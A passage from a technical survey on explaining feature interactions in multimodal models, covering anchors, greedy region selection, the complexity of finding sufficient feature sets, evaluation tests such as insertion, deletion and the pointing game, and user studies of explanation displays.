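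Derivatives can also measure interactions among more than two features. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) obtains third-order scores by applying an attribution method three times in a row, but the number of triples to list still grows combinatorially. *H-Sets* (2026) avoids listing them all by building sets step by step in image classifiers. It starts with the most important feature of an image segment, adds the features with the strongest second derivatives, and repeats the search from the strongest of these. However, if a interacts with b, and b with c, the method may group all three even if they have no third-order interaction.

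*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) extends existing saliency maps for CLIP-type models to pairs and triples by attributing the saliency scores themselves to features. In a test of a CLIP model on grids of four photos, one version of the method assigned 86 to 89% of the interaction to the correct pairs of words and photos. Other pairwise methods took much longer, according to the paper.

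For a commercial model that returns only text or probabilities, masking is the only option. When the weights are available, it is sensible to find promising pairs with derivatives and measure them with masking. Testing the 100 strongest pairs in the complete input takes at most 301 model calls: one for the complete input, up to 200 with a single feature masked, and 100 with both members of a pair masked. This corrects false positives among the 100 but can't recover an interaction whose derivative was close to zero, so it is worth testing some randomly chosen pairs as well.

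## Searching for a small set of features that fixes the prediction

Someone who asks why a model answered "white" may not need a score for every interaction. It may be enough to know a few features, such as one image patch and one word, that keep the answer "white" under almost any change to the rest of the input. Such a set is sufficient for the prediction. It can combine features from both modalities, and it is short enough to read quickly.

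### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, call a set of features an anchor if it is sufficient with high probability. The precision of a set A is the probability that the model gives its original answer when A stays in place and everything else changes at random:

$$\text{prec}(A) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ contains } A\big),$$

where x is the original input, z a randomly changed version and f the model's answer. An anchor needs a precision of at least 0.95. Its coverage is the share of randomly changed inputs that happen to contain it. The complete input always has a precision of 1 but almost no coverage, so the method looks for the anchor with the greatest coverage. For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor is "not" and "bad".

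If each feature is visible half the time, a set of k features has a coverage of 1/2^k, so the smallest set has the greatest coverage. An earlier version of the method, in *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), looked for the shortest anchor directly. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) notes that the official code for text does the same. By default, the code masks each word outside the anchor with probability one half, although the 2018 paper describes replacing words with similar ones. When several anchors qualify, the code picks one at random, according to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023). Two runs can therefore give different but correct explanations of the same prediction.

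Anchors handle a small amount of redundancy well. In the earlier example, the score is high if the word "dog" and at least one of the dog's four patches are visible. The word and any one patch form an anchor with a precision of 1. The word alone has a precision of 15/16, or 94%, just below the threshold. If the dog covered five patches, the word alone would pass the threshold at 97%, and the anchor would leave out the dog's patches.

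The features in an anchor may not interact. Suppose a patch and a word each add 2 to an additive score, and the model answers "yes" above 3. The anchor has to contain both, but their second-order difference is zero. Lopardo and colleagues show that for linear text classifiers, which have no interactions between words, the method picks the words with the largest weights (adjusted for how rare each word is) until the precision is high enough. Checking whether features in an anchor interact still requires comparing the four scores.

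People seem to find anchors easy to apply. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's answers to new questions about two pictures, and to say "I don't know" when unsure. With one anchor, 93% and 99% of their predictions were right, compared with 58% and 76% with LIME, which gives every word a weight. But with an anchor they made predictions for only about 30% of the questions, compared with 72% and 54% with LIME.

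Anchors are less useful when the model is undecided. For one income prediction with a probability of 57%, the anchor had to include nine of the person's twelve attributes, so a reader learns little from it except that almost any change would alter the answer.

### Growing a set one feature at a time

Testing every set is infeasible, so the search builds anchors step by step:

1. Start with the empty set.
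2. Add each missing feature in turn, which gives one candidate per feature.
3. Estimate the precision of each candidate on random inputs, spending most model calls on the candidates that are hard to tell apart.
4. Keep the best B candidates and extend each of them in the same way.
5. Among the sets that reach the threshold, return the one with the greatest coverage.

With B = 1, the search is greedy, so it follows a single set and can't undo a bad choice. Ribeiro and colleagues used B = 10. Alibi, a software library that includes the method, uses B = 1 by default, according to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base module*.

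For the 226 features of the CLIP example, a greedy search (B = 1) tests 226 single features, then 225 pairs, then 224 of the 1,898,400 possible triples. With B = 10, it tests about 2,200 pairs and at most 2,240 triples, or 0.12% of all possible triples. If each candidate takes 100 model calls on average and the model handles ten calls per second, the three steps take about 2 hours with B = 1 and 13 hours with B = 10. Ribeiro and colleagues needed a few seconds to a few minutes per explanation with the much smaller models of 2018.

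The search's statistical guarantee applies only to individual greedy steps. With the paper's settings, the candidate chosen at a step is, with 95% probability, at most ten percentage points less precise than the best candidate at that step. The finished anchor may still be far from the best anchor, because the best one may contain features that the search dropped early.

### Anchors for questions about pictures

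The 2016 paper already applied anchors to a model that answers questions about pictures. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that an explanation could use the image, the question or both, but they kept the image fixed and searched only the words. The model answered "banana" to "What is the mustache made of?", and the anchor was the single word "What". The model gave the same answer to "What is the ground made of?" and to about 95% of the other questions containing "What". For a question about the number of bananas, the model answered "2" and the anchor was "many". It also answered "2" to questions about the number of zebras and planes.

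These anchors reveal a flaw in the model, but they don't show that its answer didn't depend on the picture. The photo contained bananas and was never changed, so the true sufficient set is "What" plus the entire image. Testing whether the word suffices without the image would require changing the image as well.

Hessel and Lee object that the method explains only single predictions, does not consider multimodal models, and would not be guaranteed to consider multimodal anchors. The first objection matters for their purpose of judging a model on a whole dataset, but not for someone who wants to explain one answer. The second is too strong given the picture-question examples, although the search in those examples covered only one modality. The third is correct, even if patches and words go into one list of features.

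### When words alone reach the threshold

Suppose the question is "What color is the cup?", one patch shows a white cup, and the model answers "white". In this invented example, only three words and that patch affect the answer:

| Visible features | How often the answer stays "white" |
|---|---|
| "cup" and the cup patch, with or without other words | 96% |
| "what", "color" and "cup", without the patch | 94% |
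| "what" and "color", without "cup" | 90% |
| "what" but not "color", without both "cup" and the patch | 60% |
| "color" but not "what", without both "cup" and the patch | 50% |
| Neither "what" nor "color", without both "cup" and the patch | 0% |

The model has learned that "white" is a common answer to questions about color, so the words make that answer much more likely even without the image. If each feature outside the candidate set is visible half the time, a greedy search proceeds as follows.

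| Step | Precision of the candidates | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "what" 80.8%, "color" 77.0%, "cup" 73.5%, patch 73.0% | "what" |
| 2 | with "color" 92.5%, with "cup" 86.5%, with the patch 85.5% | "what", "color" |
| 3 | with "cup" 95.0%, with the patch 93.0% | "what", "color", "cup" |

The search stops with an anchor made entirely of words. It tested the patch alone in the first step and together with "what" after that, but never tested the pair of "cup" and the patch. That pair is the better anchor by the method's own standard, because it has a precision of 96% and, with two features instead of three, twice the coverage.

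The first anchor suggests that the model guessed from the wording, while the second suggests that it relied on the cup. Both anchors are valid, since a prediction can have several sufficient sets. The second also reflects a real interaction between the word "cup" and the patch. Averaged over the other features, the precision is 96% with both, 51% with only the word, 50% with only the patch and 50% with neither, which gives an interaction of 0.45. An anchor made of words therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the image. Masking the image is a better test of that.

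### Making the search consider both modalities

The simplest fix is to require at least one feature from each modality, so the search has to add a patch to the three words. Adding the cup patch gives a precision of 96%, but adding any background patch gives 95%, and telling these apart reliably takes thousands of model calls. The search may therefore add a meaningless patch. Trying to remove the words afterwards exposes this with few extra calls. If the set contains the cup patch, "what" and "color" can both be removed without lowering the precision, but if it contains a background patch, removing any of the three words lowers the precision below the threshold.

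Keeping more candidates would also work here. With B = 3, the search keeps "cup" after the first step and pairs it with the patch in the second. In a real input, though, more than ten features could easily rank above both, especially if the question is long. Raising B to 50 increases the number of pairs tested in the second step from about 2,200 to 10,025. Even then, the search can miss an exclusive-or, where neither feature has any effect on average.

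Starting the search from all 5,880 cross-modal pairs ensures that none is missed, but at 100 calls per pair, it takes 588,000 calls, or 16 hours. Using 8 objects and 6 phrases as features leaves only 48 pairs, which take 8 minutes.

A faster way to start from pairs is to reuse the same random masks for all of them. If each feature is visible half the time, about a quarter of the masks leave both members of a given pair visible, and these masks supply the random inputs needed to estimate the pair's precision. With 10,000 masks, which take 17 minutes, each pair gets about 2,500 inputs, enough to measure a precision near 95% with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. Each triple gets about 1,250, so one could estimate the precision of all 1,898,400 triples without further model calls, then retest the best ones on new masks, since some will have scored well by luck. This works only if the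 masks are independent. It also fails for large sets, because a given set of ten features is fully visible in only about ten of the 10,000 masks.

### How hard it is to find the smallest set

Computer scientists have studied a stricter version of the problem, in which the kept features must fix the answer for every possible value of the others. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) shows how the difficulty depends on the model, as its results for three types illustrate:

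| Model | Checking one given set | Finding out whether a set of at most k features suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (one weighted sum and a cutoff) | Easy | Easy |
| Free binary decision diagram (a generalized decision tree) | Easy | NP-complete, even for decision trees |
| Multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) | co-NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Easy" means that some method solves the problem in time that grows at most as a power of the problem's size. Nobody knows such a method for NP-complete or co-NP-complete problems, and most researchers believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, because even if one guesses the right set, checking it is still difficult. The search is easy for a perceptron because its features contribute separately, so checking the k most important ones is enough. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with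 Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that the search is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete for neural networks when the other features may vary only within a certain distance, whether the inputs are discrete or continuous.

Anchors only need a precision of 95%, but *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) shows that finding them is still hard. The paper measures precision on a fixed list of inputs, so checking a set only requires counting. It also looks for any set that contains no smaller sufficient set, which need not be the smallest one overall. Even so, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find such a set for a neural network or a collection of trees. Part of the difficulty is that keeping an additional feature can lower the precision, for instance if it is a word that counts against the answer. A set may therefore fall below 95% after the removal of any single feature and still reach 95%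 after the removal of two.

These worst-case results describe how the work grows with the number of features, and they don't rule out an exact answer for a small input. With 8 objects and 6 phrases, an exhaustive test takes 16,384 model calls and gives the precision of every set under random masking, which identifies the smallest anchor. Limiting the size of the anchor, for example to three features, also helps, because the number of triples grows only with the cube of the number of features.

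### Choosing image regions greedily

Recent work on multimodal language models fixes the prompt and searches the image. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, divide the image into 64 superpixels and rank them with a method called EAGLE. It looks for regions that are enough to produce the original answer and whose removal destroys it. If V is the set of all regions and v the total probability of the answer's tokens, the score of a set S is, apart from a constant,

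$$F(S) = v(S) + v(V) - v(V \setminus S).$$

EAGLE repeatedly adds the region that raises F most until it has ranked all 64 regions. It tests 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 candidates, each with two model calls, one on the selected regions and one on the rest.

Chen and colleagues tested the ranking by restoring regions to an empty image in ranked order and averaging the probability of the answer along the way, a measure they call insertion. On photo captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EAGLE scored 0.70, compared with 0.56 for the better of two gradient-based methods. The gap was much smaller on questions about pictures, at 0.78 against 0.75. EAGLE needed 18 GB of memory for a caption, while the gradient-based methods needed 47 and 97 GB. However, EAGLE took over seven minutes, and the other two took about one minute or less. The comparison favors EAGLE somewhat, because its search selects regions by almost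 the same quantity that the test measures.

*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of model calls. It tests all remaining regions once, sets the weak ones aside, and retests only a small group of promising ones before it scans the whole image again. The table shows results for captions of 275 photos, including those for RISE, which averages the model's scores over random masks. Deletion is the average probability as regions disappear in ranked order, so lower is better.

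| Model | Method | Model calls | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Greedy search | 4,169 | 0.641 | 0.437 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | PhaseWin | 1,413 | 0.635 | 0.452 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | RISE | 5,000 | 0.561 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Greedy search | 2,932 | 0.628 | 0.435 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | PhaseWin | 1,402 | 0.616 | 0.447 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RISE | 5,000 | 0.554 | 0.502 |

### What the greedy guarantee assumes

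Papers on greedy selection often cite a classical theorem. If a score starts at zero, never falls when a region is added, and is submodular, a greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best score possible for a set of the same size. Submodular means that a region never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. In terms of the second-order difference, this requires

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) \le 0$$

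for every pair and every kept set. The theorem therefore assumes that no two features ever have a positive interaction, which excludes the combinations that a multimodal explanation most needs to find.

Some scores meet this condition. *MMTok* (2025) selects patches so that each target token has a similar patch among them, and a second similar patch adds little. But its score measures similarity rather than the model's answer, and the selection is meant to make the model faster. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) claims that its scores are submodular and that the guarantee therefore holds for its explanations. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) concedes that interactions between regions may break the condition, and Chen and colleagues say that their score may not strictly satisfy it. *AIM-CoT* (2025), which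 selects regions to help a model reason, tests the condition by adding the same region to a smaller and a larger set, and reports that the gain tends to be smaller for the larger set. There could still be a few strong positive interactions despite this tendency.

Gu and colleagues settle the matter for the two-part score F. Let S′ contain every region except i, j and those in S. The interaction of i and j in F is then

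$$\Delta^F_{ij}(S) = \Delta_{ij}(S) - \Delta_{ij}(S').$$

Swapping S and S′ reverses the sign, so if F has a negative interaction anywhere, it has an equally large positive one elsewhere. F can therefore be submodular only if it has no interactions, and the 63% guarantee doesn't apply to EAGLE except in that trivial case.

They offer a replacement guarantee, which approaches the same 63% under favorable settings, minus an allowance for small effects. It assumes that the regions form blocks, such as the parts of one object, and that the first visible region of a block brings nearly all of the block's gain. This sounds plausible for redundant patches, but F can't behave this way if a block has two or more regions. A region's gain in F is the same whether it comes first or last, since in both cases it equals

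$$v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing) + v(V) - v(V \setminus \{i\}).$$

Under the assumption, adding the region would give a large gain if it came first and almost none if it came after the rest of its block. The support for PhaseWin therefore comes from its good measured results, not from the theorem.

The formula also suggests why greedy search works as well as it does. If two features raise the score only together, neither has an effect alone, but removing either from the complete input cancels the whole increase. Both therefore have a large gain from the start, and the search can find them. If the two features are redundant, each has a large effect alone, so the search can find them too.

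Adding the question's words to the search would make it cross-modal and require relatively few extra model calls. With 6 phrases and 64 regions, a full ranking takes 4,970 calls instead of 4,160. But effects of opposite sign can still cancel. In the earlier example "Is the dog not white?", the dog has equal and opposite effects with and without "not". Its gain in F is zero both before and after the search selects "not", so the dog ranks no higher than a patch of grass.

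## Checking whether an explanation found the right interactions

Testing every kept set is practical only up to about 25 features. Exact scores for larger inputs require a model whose structure allows a shortcut, such as a collection of decision trees. No such shortcut is available for CLIP, so an explanation of a full image and caption usually can't be compared with exact scores. Smaller inputs allow a direct comparison. Thies and colleagues divide the sum of squared errors over all interactions by the sum of the squared exact scores. A result of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than reporting zero for every interaction. Anyone can run this check on their own model by grouping the input into 14 objects and phrases, computing the exact scores from all 16,384 kept sets, and measuring how close a method gets to them using 1,000 of those sets. This catches programming mistakes and wrong scaling,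 but a method that passes can still fail with 226 features, where there are far more candidate interactions for the same number of model calls.

As the snowboard example showed, human annotations are a poor substitute for exact scores because they describe the picture rather than the model. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which explains the answers of large vision-language models, points out that scoring an explanation by its agreement with human attention can penalize it for following the model's hallucinations.

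### Predicting the score on new masks

The most direct test for larger inputs uses new masks that weren't used to make the explanation. For each mask, one adds up the explanation's terms for the visible features and compares the total with the model's score for the masked input. R² measures the fit, but only if the totals and scores are on the same scale. Saliency maps usually aren't on the model's scale, so Baniecki and colleagues use rank correlation over 1,000 masks per input instead. This measure is more lenient, because predictions that are all double the model's scores still get a perfect 1. Even so, the methods they compared with FIxLIP, their regression on masked inputs, reached only about 0.5.

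Test results also depend on the choice of masks. FIxLIP did much better when fitted with 70% of features visible and tested with 30% visible than when fitted with 30% visible and tested with 70%, which is another reason to fit explanations on lightly masked inputs.

A good fit can still come almost entirely from single features. In the earlier example with the word "dog" and four patches, the word alone reached an R² of 0.88. To test only the cross-modal part, one can draw two random image masks, A and A′, and two random text masks, B and B′, and calculate

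$$v(A,B) - v(A',B) - v(A,B') + v(A',B').$$

Everything that depends on the image alone or the text alone cancels. A pairwise explanation predicts the result as

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} e_{\{i,j\}}\,(a_i - a'_i)(b_j - b'_j),$$

where a_i is 1 if patch i is visible under mask A and 0 otherwise, and b_j is the same for word j under mask B. With 1,000 model calls, one can make 250 such comparisons. An explanation without cross-modal terms predicts zero every time, so its single effects can't make it look good.

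### Inserting and deleting features

The usual insertion and deletion tests restore or remove features in the order of a saliency map. Baniecki and colleagues extend them to interactions. For every size k, they take the k features with the highest predicted score and the k features with the lowest, run the model on both sets, and add up the differences:

$$\sum_{k} \left[\, v(M_k^{\max}) - v(M_k^{\min}) \,\right].$$

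With a saliency map, the best set of features always contains the best smaller set. This may not be true when interactions count. Suppose a patch showing a cat adds 0.30 to the score, a patch showing a dog adds 0.10, the word "dog" adds 0.10, and the interaction between the dog patch and the word adds another 0.40. The best single feature is the cat patch, but the best pair is the dog patch and the word "dog", which together add 0.60.

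There are too many sets of features to try them all, so Baniecki and colleagues build them greedily, starting from each feature in turn. Starting only from the cat would miss the best pair. The search can take a few minutes for 226 features. Because it is greedy, a poor result may be due to the search rather than the explanation.

In a test of the smaller CLIP model on 1,000 captioned photos from MS-COCO, FIxLIP separated high-scoring sets from low-scoring ones better than the other methods. It also found features whose removal raised the similarity. The photos were those the models scored as best matching their captions, so the result may not hold for captions that fit badly.

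XCLIP, the method that averages derivatives, did poorly, which Baniecki and colleagues attribute to its omission of single effects and within-modality interactions. That is plausible, because the test masks image and text together, so choosing the best set of words and patches depends on which words are worth keeping and which patches duplicate each other. But FIxLIP also has a separate advantage, because it was fitted to the same kind of masks that the test uses. Repeating the test after removing single effects and within-modality interactions from FIxLIP would show how much each cause contributes.

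XCLIP looked much better in its own paper. Moeller and colleagues removed or restored features in one modality while leaving the other complete, which is an easier task for a list of patch-word scores. XCLIP beat every alternative when they changed the image. When they deleted words, it practically tied with InteractionLIME, which fits patch-word weights to masked inputs, on OpenAI's model (1.06 against 1.07, where lower is better). It lost to InteractionLIME on a fine-tuned LAION model (4.32 against 4.05).

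Heavily masked inputs cause problems for both versions of the test, so *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) reports results only for the first 10%, 20% and 30% of the image removed or restored. This limit is sensible when the goal is to explain the complete input.

### Four photos in one image

The pointing game tests explanations on inputs where the right answer is obvious. Baniecki and colleagues joined four ImageNet photos into one image, for example of a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, and used the names of one to four of these objects as the text. An interaction counts as correct if it is positive and links a word to its own photo, or negative and links the word to a different photo. The score is the share of total interaction strength, ignoring signs, that comes from correct interactions. The table gives averages over 500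 inputs for each number of named objects. GAME and Grad-ECLIP are saliency methods for CLIP.

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP, four versions | 0.78–0.83 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.81–0.86 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

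Baniecki and colleagues give 0.25 as the score for chance. This is correct if the random interaction values are all positive, but if half were negative the score would be 0.50, and an explanation that made every interaction equally negative would score 0.75. FIxLIP and XCLIP score above 0.75 when the text names two or more objects.

Saliency methods can't do well on the test with four objects. A saliency map has one score per patch, so the test presumably uses the same map for all four words. A positive patch is then right for one word and wrong for the other three, so a map with only positive scores gets exactly 0.25 whichever patches it highlights. The result shows that one map can't distinguish the patches for four different words, but not that Grad-ECLIP highlights the wrong patches. With a single object, Grad-ECLIP scores 0.68, close to XCLIP's 0.73.

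XCLIP can win the pointing game but do worse on insertion and deletion because the tests measure different things. The pointing game uses only cross-modal interactions, and multiplying all of them by ten wouldn't change the result. Insertion and deletion results depend on how all the terms add up. An explanation should do well on the pointing game if it is meant to show which object a word refers to, and on insertion and deletion if it is meant to predict what happens when parts of the input are removed. Baniecki and colleagues designed these versions of both tests, but a competing method won the pointing game, which suggests that it isn't biased toward their own method.

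The pointing game also assumes that the model matches every word to the right photo. If CLIP confuses the husky with the cat, a faithful explanation loses points. This makes it hard to compare models. With four objects, FIxLIP scored 0.89 for SigLIP-2 and 0.85 for CLIP, and Baniecki and colleagues conclude that SigLIP-2 is easier to explain faithfully. But SigLIP-2 might have scored higher because it is better at matching words to photos.

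### Planting a known interaction

Researchers can test an explanation method on data with a known, planted interaction, so the correct answer doesn't depend on what people see in a picture. Thies and colleagues draw random Möbius coefficients, build a value function from them, and check whether a method recovers the interactions. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) uses an exclusive-or across two modalities as the planted interaction.

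Planting an interaction in training data is less reliable than testing on a known function, because the model may not learn the planted interaction. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) therefore tests explanation methods twice, first on the true function and then on models trained on noisy samples from it. All the errors in the first test come from the explanation method, but some in the second may occur because the model didn't learn the true function.

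It is just as useful to plant nothing and count the false alarms. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which studies how language models' answers vary with the attributes of invented personas, starts from real answers and scrambles whatever the separate attributes don't explain. Any interaction that a method then reports is false. The same idea works for a single image and caption. Let I be the whole image and T the whole text, and replace the model's score with

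$$v_0(A,B) = v(A,T) + v(I,B) - v(I,T).$$

The function v₀ keeps the real interactions within the image and within the text but has no cross-modal ones, so any cross-modal interaction that a method reports for it is false. The strongest of these false scores shows how large a false alarm can get, and weaker scores in the real explanation deserve little trust. With 5,880 pairs, a false-alarm rate of just 1% would produce about 59 false interactions. One can then add 0.2 to v₀ whenever a chosen patch and word are both visible, and check whether the method finds this planted interaction. Planting an interaction among three features, or an exclusive-or, tests the cases that pairwise scores and trees are most likely to miss.

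### Warning signs

Three kinds of instability are easy to check for:

- **The scores change with the random seed.** There are probably too few masks. Make the explanation twice from independent masks and compare the results.
- **The scores change with the masking method.** The stand-in may be adding evidence of its own or leaving some behind. Measure the strongest pairs again with a second stand-in, such as a blur instead of gray. Swift and colleagues did this for their glioma models, replacing a missing modality with average, shuffled and zero values.
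- **The scores change with the number of calls.** Double the calls until the strongest pairs stay the same. If the fit on new masks levels off at a low value, more calls won't help, and the explanation probably needs larger sets or different features.

For the first check, a single number can summarize the agreement. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, select interactions in tables of data by training two models on separate samples and measuring how much of one model's pattern the other reproduces. Applied to two explanations with pair scores e and e′, their ratio becomes

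$$\theta = \frac{\sum e_{\{i,j\}}\, e'_{\{i,j\}}}{\sum e_{\{i,j\}}^2}.$$

Independent errors cancel on average in the numerator of θ but not in the denominator, so if θ is 0.6, roughly 40% of the first explanation's squared strength is noise.

Gao and Sun compared the interactions in two models of French car insurance data. The strongest interaction in the first model was between a vehicle's age and its brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. The second model reproduced only 3% of the fifth strongest, between age and region. Gao and Sun also require a minimum strength, because two models can agree on a pattern that is too weak to matter. Even then, two models can share a mistake, as when two tree proxies both miss the same exclusive-or.

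Their question differs slightly from the one here. An interaction that a model learned from noise is a false discovery about car insurance, but an explanation of the model should still include it because the model uses it to make predictions.

### Making thousands of scores readable

An explanation with 25,425 numbers is too long to read in full, so readers see only a selection of them. Baniecki and colleagues illustrate different ways to make that selection with a photo of an elephant and a white bird.

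A heat map for one chosen word shows only that word's interactions. For "elephant", it highlights the animal's body and, in the caption, the word "small". It can't show that an interaction depends on a third feature. The color scale can also mislead. When Baniecki and colleagues scaled image and text separately in an ordinary importance map, the bird's patch and the word "elephant" both appeared at full intensity, although the word had the higher score. Heat maps for different words also need a common scale, or a word with hardly any interactions will look as vivid as the most important one.

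Drawing the strongest pairs as lines between patches and words gives a better overview, but it hides how much lies below the cutoff. Suppose 20 pairs have a strength of 0.02 each and the other 5,860 cross-modal pairs average 0.0002. The lines then cover a total strength of 0.40 and leave out 1.17. Stating next to the picture what share of the total the lines cover would fix this. An interaction among three features also appears as three lines, so it looks the same as three separate pairwise interactions.

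The third display shows one selected subset and masks everything else. In the elephant photo, the best seven features all concern the elephant, while a search that starts from the bird finds a set of four about the bird. A reader who sees only one set won't know about the other. The display also doesn't show which members of the set interact, or whether any do, since even an additive model has a best subset. But the set's predicted score is easy to verify with one model call.

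The design of *FINCH* (2025), a tool for displaying larger interactions, draws partly on conversations with three machine-learning experts. The experts wanted to see whether each interaction raises or lowers the prediction and what is unusual about the case being explained. Such conversations can't show whether a display helps people understand a model.

### Do people understand models better?

The MultiViz study by Liang and colleagues is still the main evidence on cross-modal interactions. It tested the two displays compared at the beginning and three fuller ones, with three participants per display. All 15 participants knew machine learning and had, or were working toward, a graduate degree in a technical field. They predicted a model's outputs on 20 examples per task. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, and each row's display adds something to the one above it.

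| Display | Questions about pictures | Movie genres | Emotion in videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance within each modality | 55.0 | 50.0 | 71.7 |
| + cross-modal interactions | 65.0 | 53.7 | 76.7 |
| + what activates the model's internal features here | 61.7 | 56.7 | 78.3 |
| + other examples that activate the same features | 71.7 | 61.7 | 100.0 |
| + the weight of each feature in the prediction | 81.7 | 65.0 | 100.0 |

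Cross-modal interactions account for 10 of the 26.7 points gained on questions about pictures. Most of the rest came from similar examples and prediction weights, which a list of interactions doesn't contain. A follow-up with 100 examples and the full display gave 80%, so the 81.7% result wasn't specific to the original 20 examples.

In a second experiment, ten people sorted a model's errors into failures to perceive one modality, failures to connect the modalities and failures in the final prediction. Five used MultiViz and five saw no visualization. On questions about pictures, agreement was 0.60 among the MultiViz users and 0.14 among the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and average confidence was 4.2 out of 5 compared with 2.2. But nobody knew the true categories, so the MultiViz users may have agreed because the display misled them all in the same way.

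In the most convincing result, MultiViz helped uncover a bug. Three people used it to examine LXMERT and found that two internal features linked to the model's errors concerned color. The model was right only 5.5% of the time when either its answer or the correct one was "blue". Liang and colleagues traced this to widely used code that swapped the red and blue channels of every image. The interactions often looked correct, with the right word linked to the right object, so a map of interactions alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

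There seems to be no newer user study of cross-modal interaction explanations, and Baniecki and colleagues leave the usability of their displays to future work. Research on saliency maps gives reason for caution. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies and found that the maps had no effect more often than they helped. They also led people to agree with wrong predictions.

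People are poor judges of whether an explanation helps them. In *Why do These Match?* (2019), users guessed which pair of images a similarity model would score as the better match. On a set of fashion photos, saliency maps lowered their accuracy to 56.7%, yet every user called the maps helpful. Adding descriptive attributes to the maps raised accuracy to 70.0%, but only 55.6% of users found that version helpful. A study of interaction displays should therefore measure how well people predict the model's output rather than how helpful they find the display.

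It is best to ask people to predict the output for a changed input, since an interaction describes how the effect of one feature changes with another. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) asked people to predict the output of image classifiers for patches they had not seen together before. For the dog photo, one could ask what happens to the answer if the word "white" is removed, and then if the brown dog is removed too.

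Using language models instead of human participants would make such studies cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can answer without using the explanation. A capable model can often work out the answer from the picture and question alone, so any such study needs a comparison group that receives no explanation.
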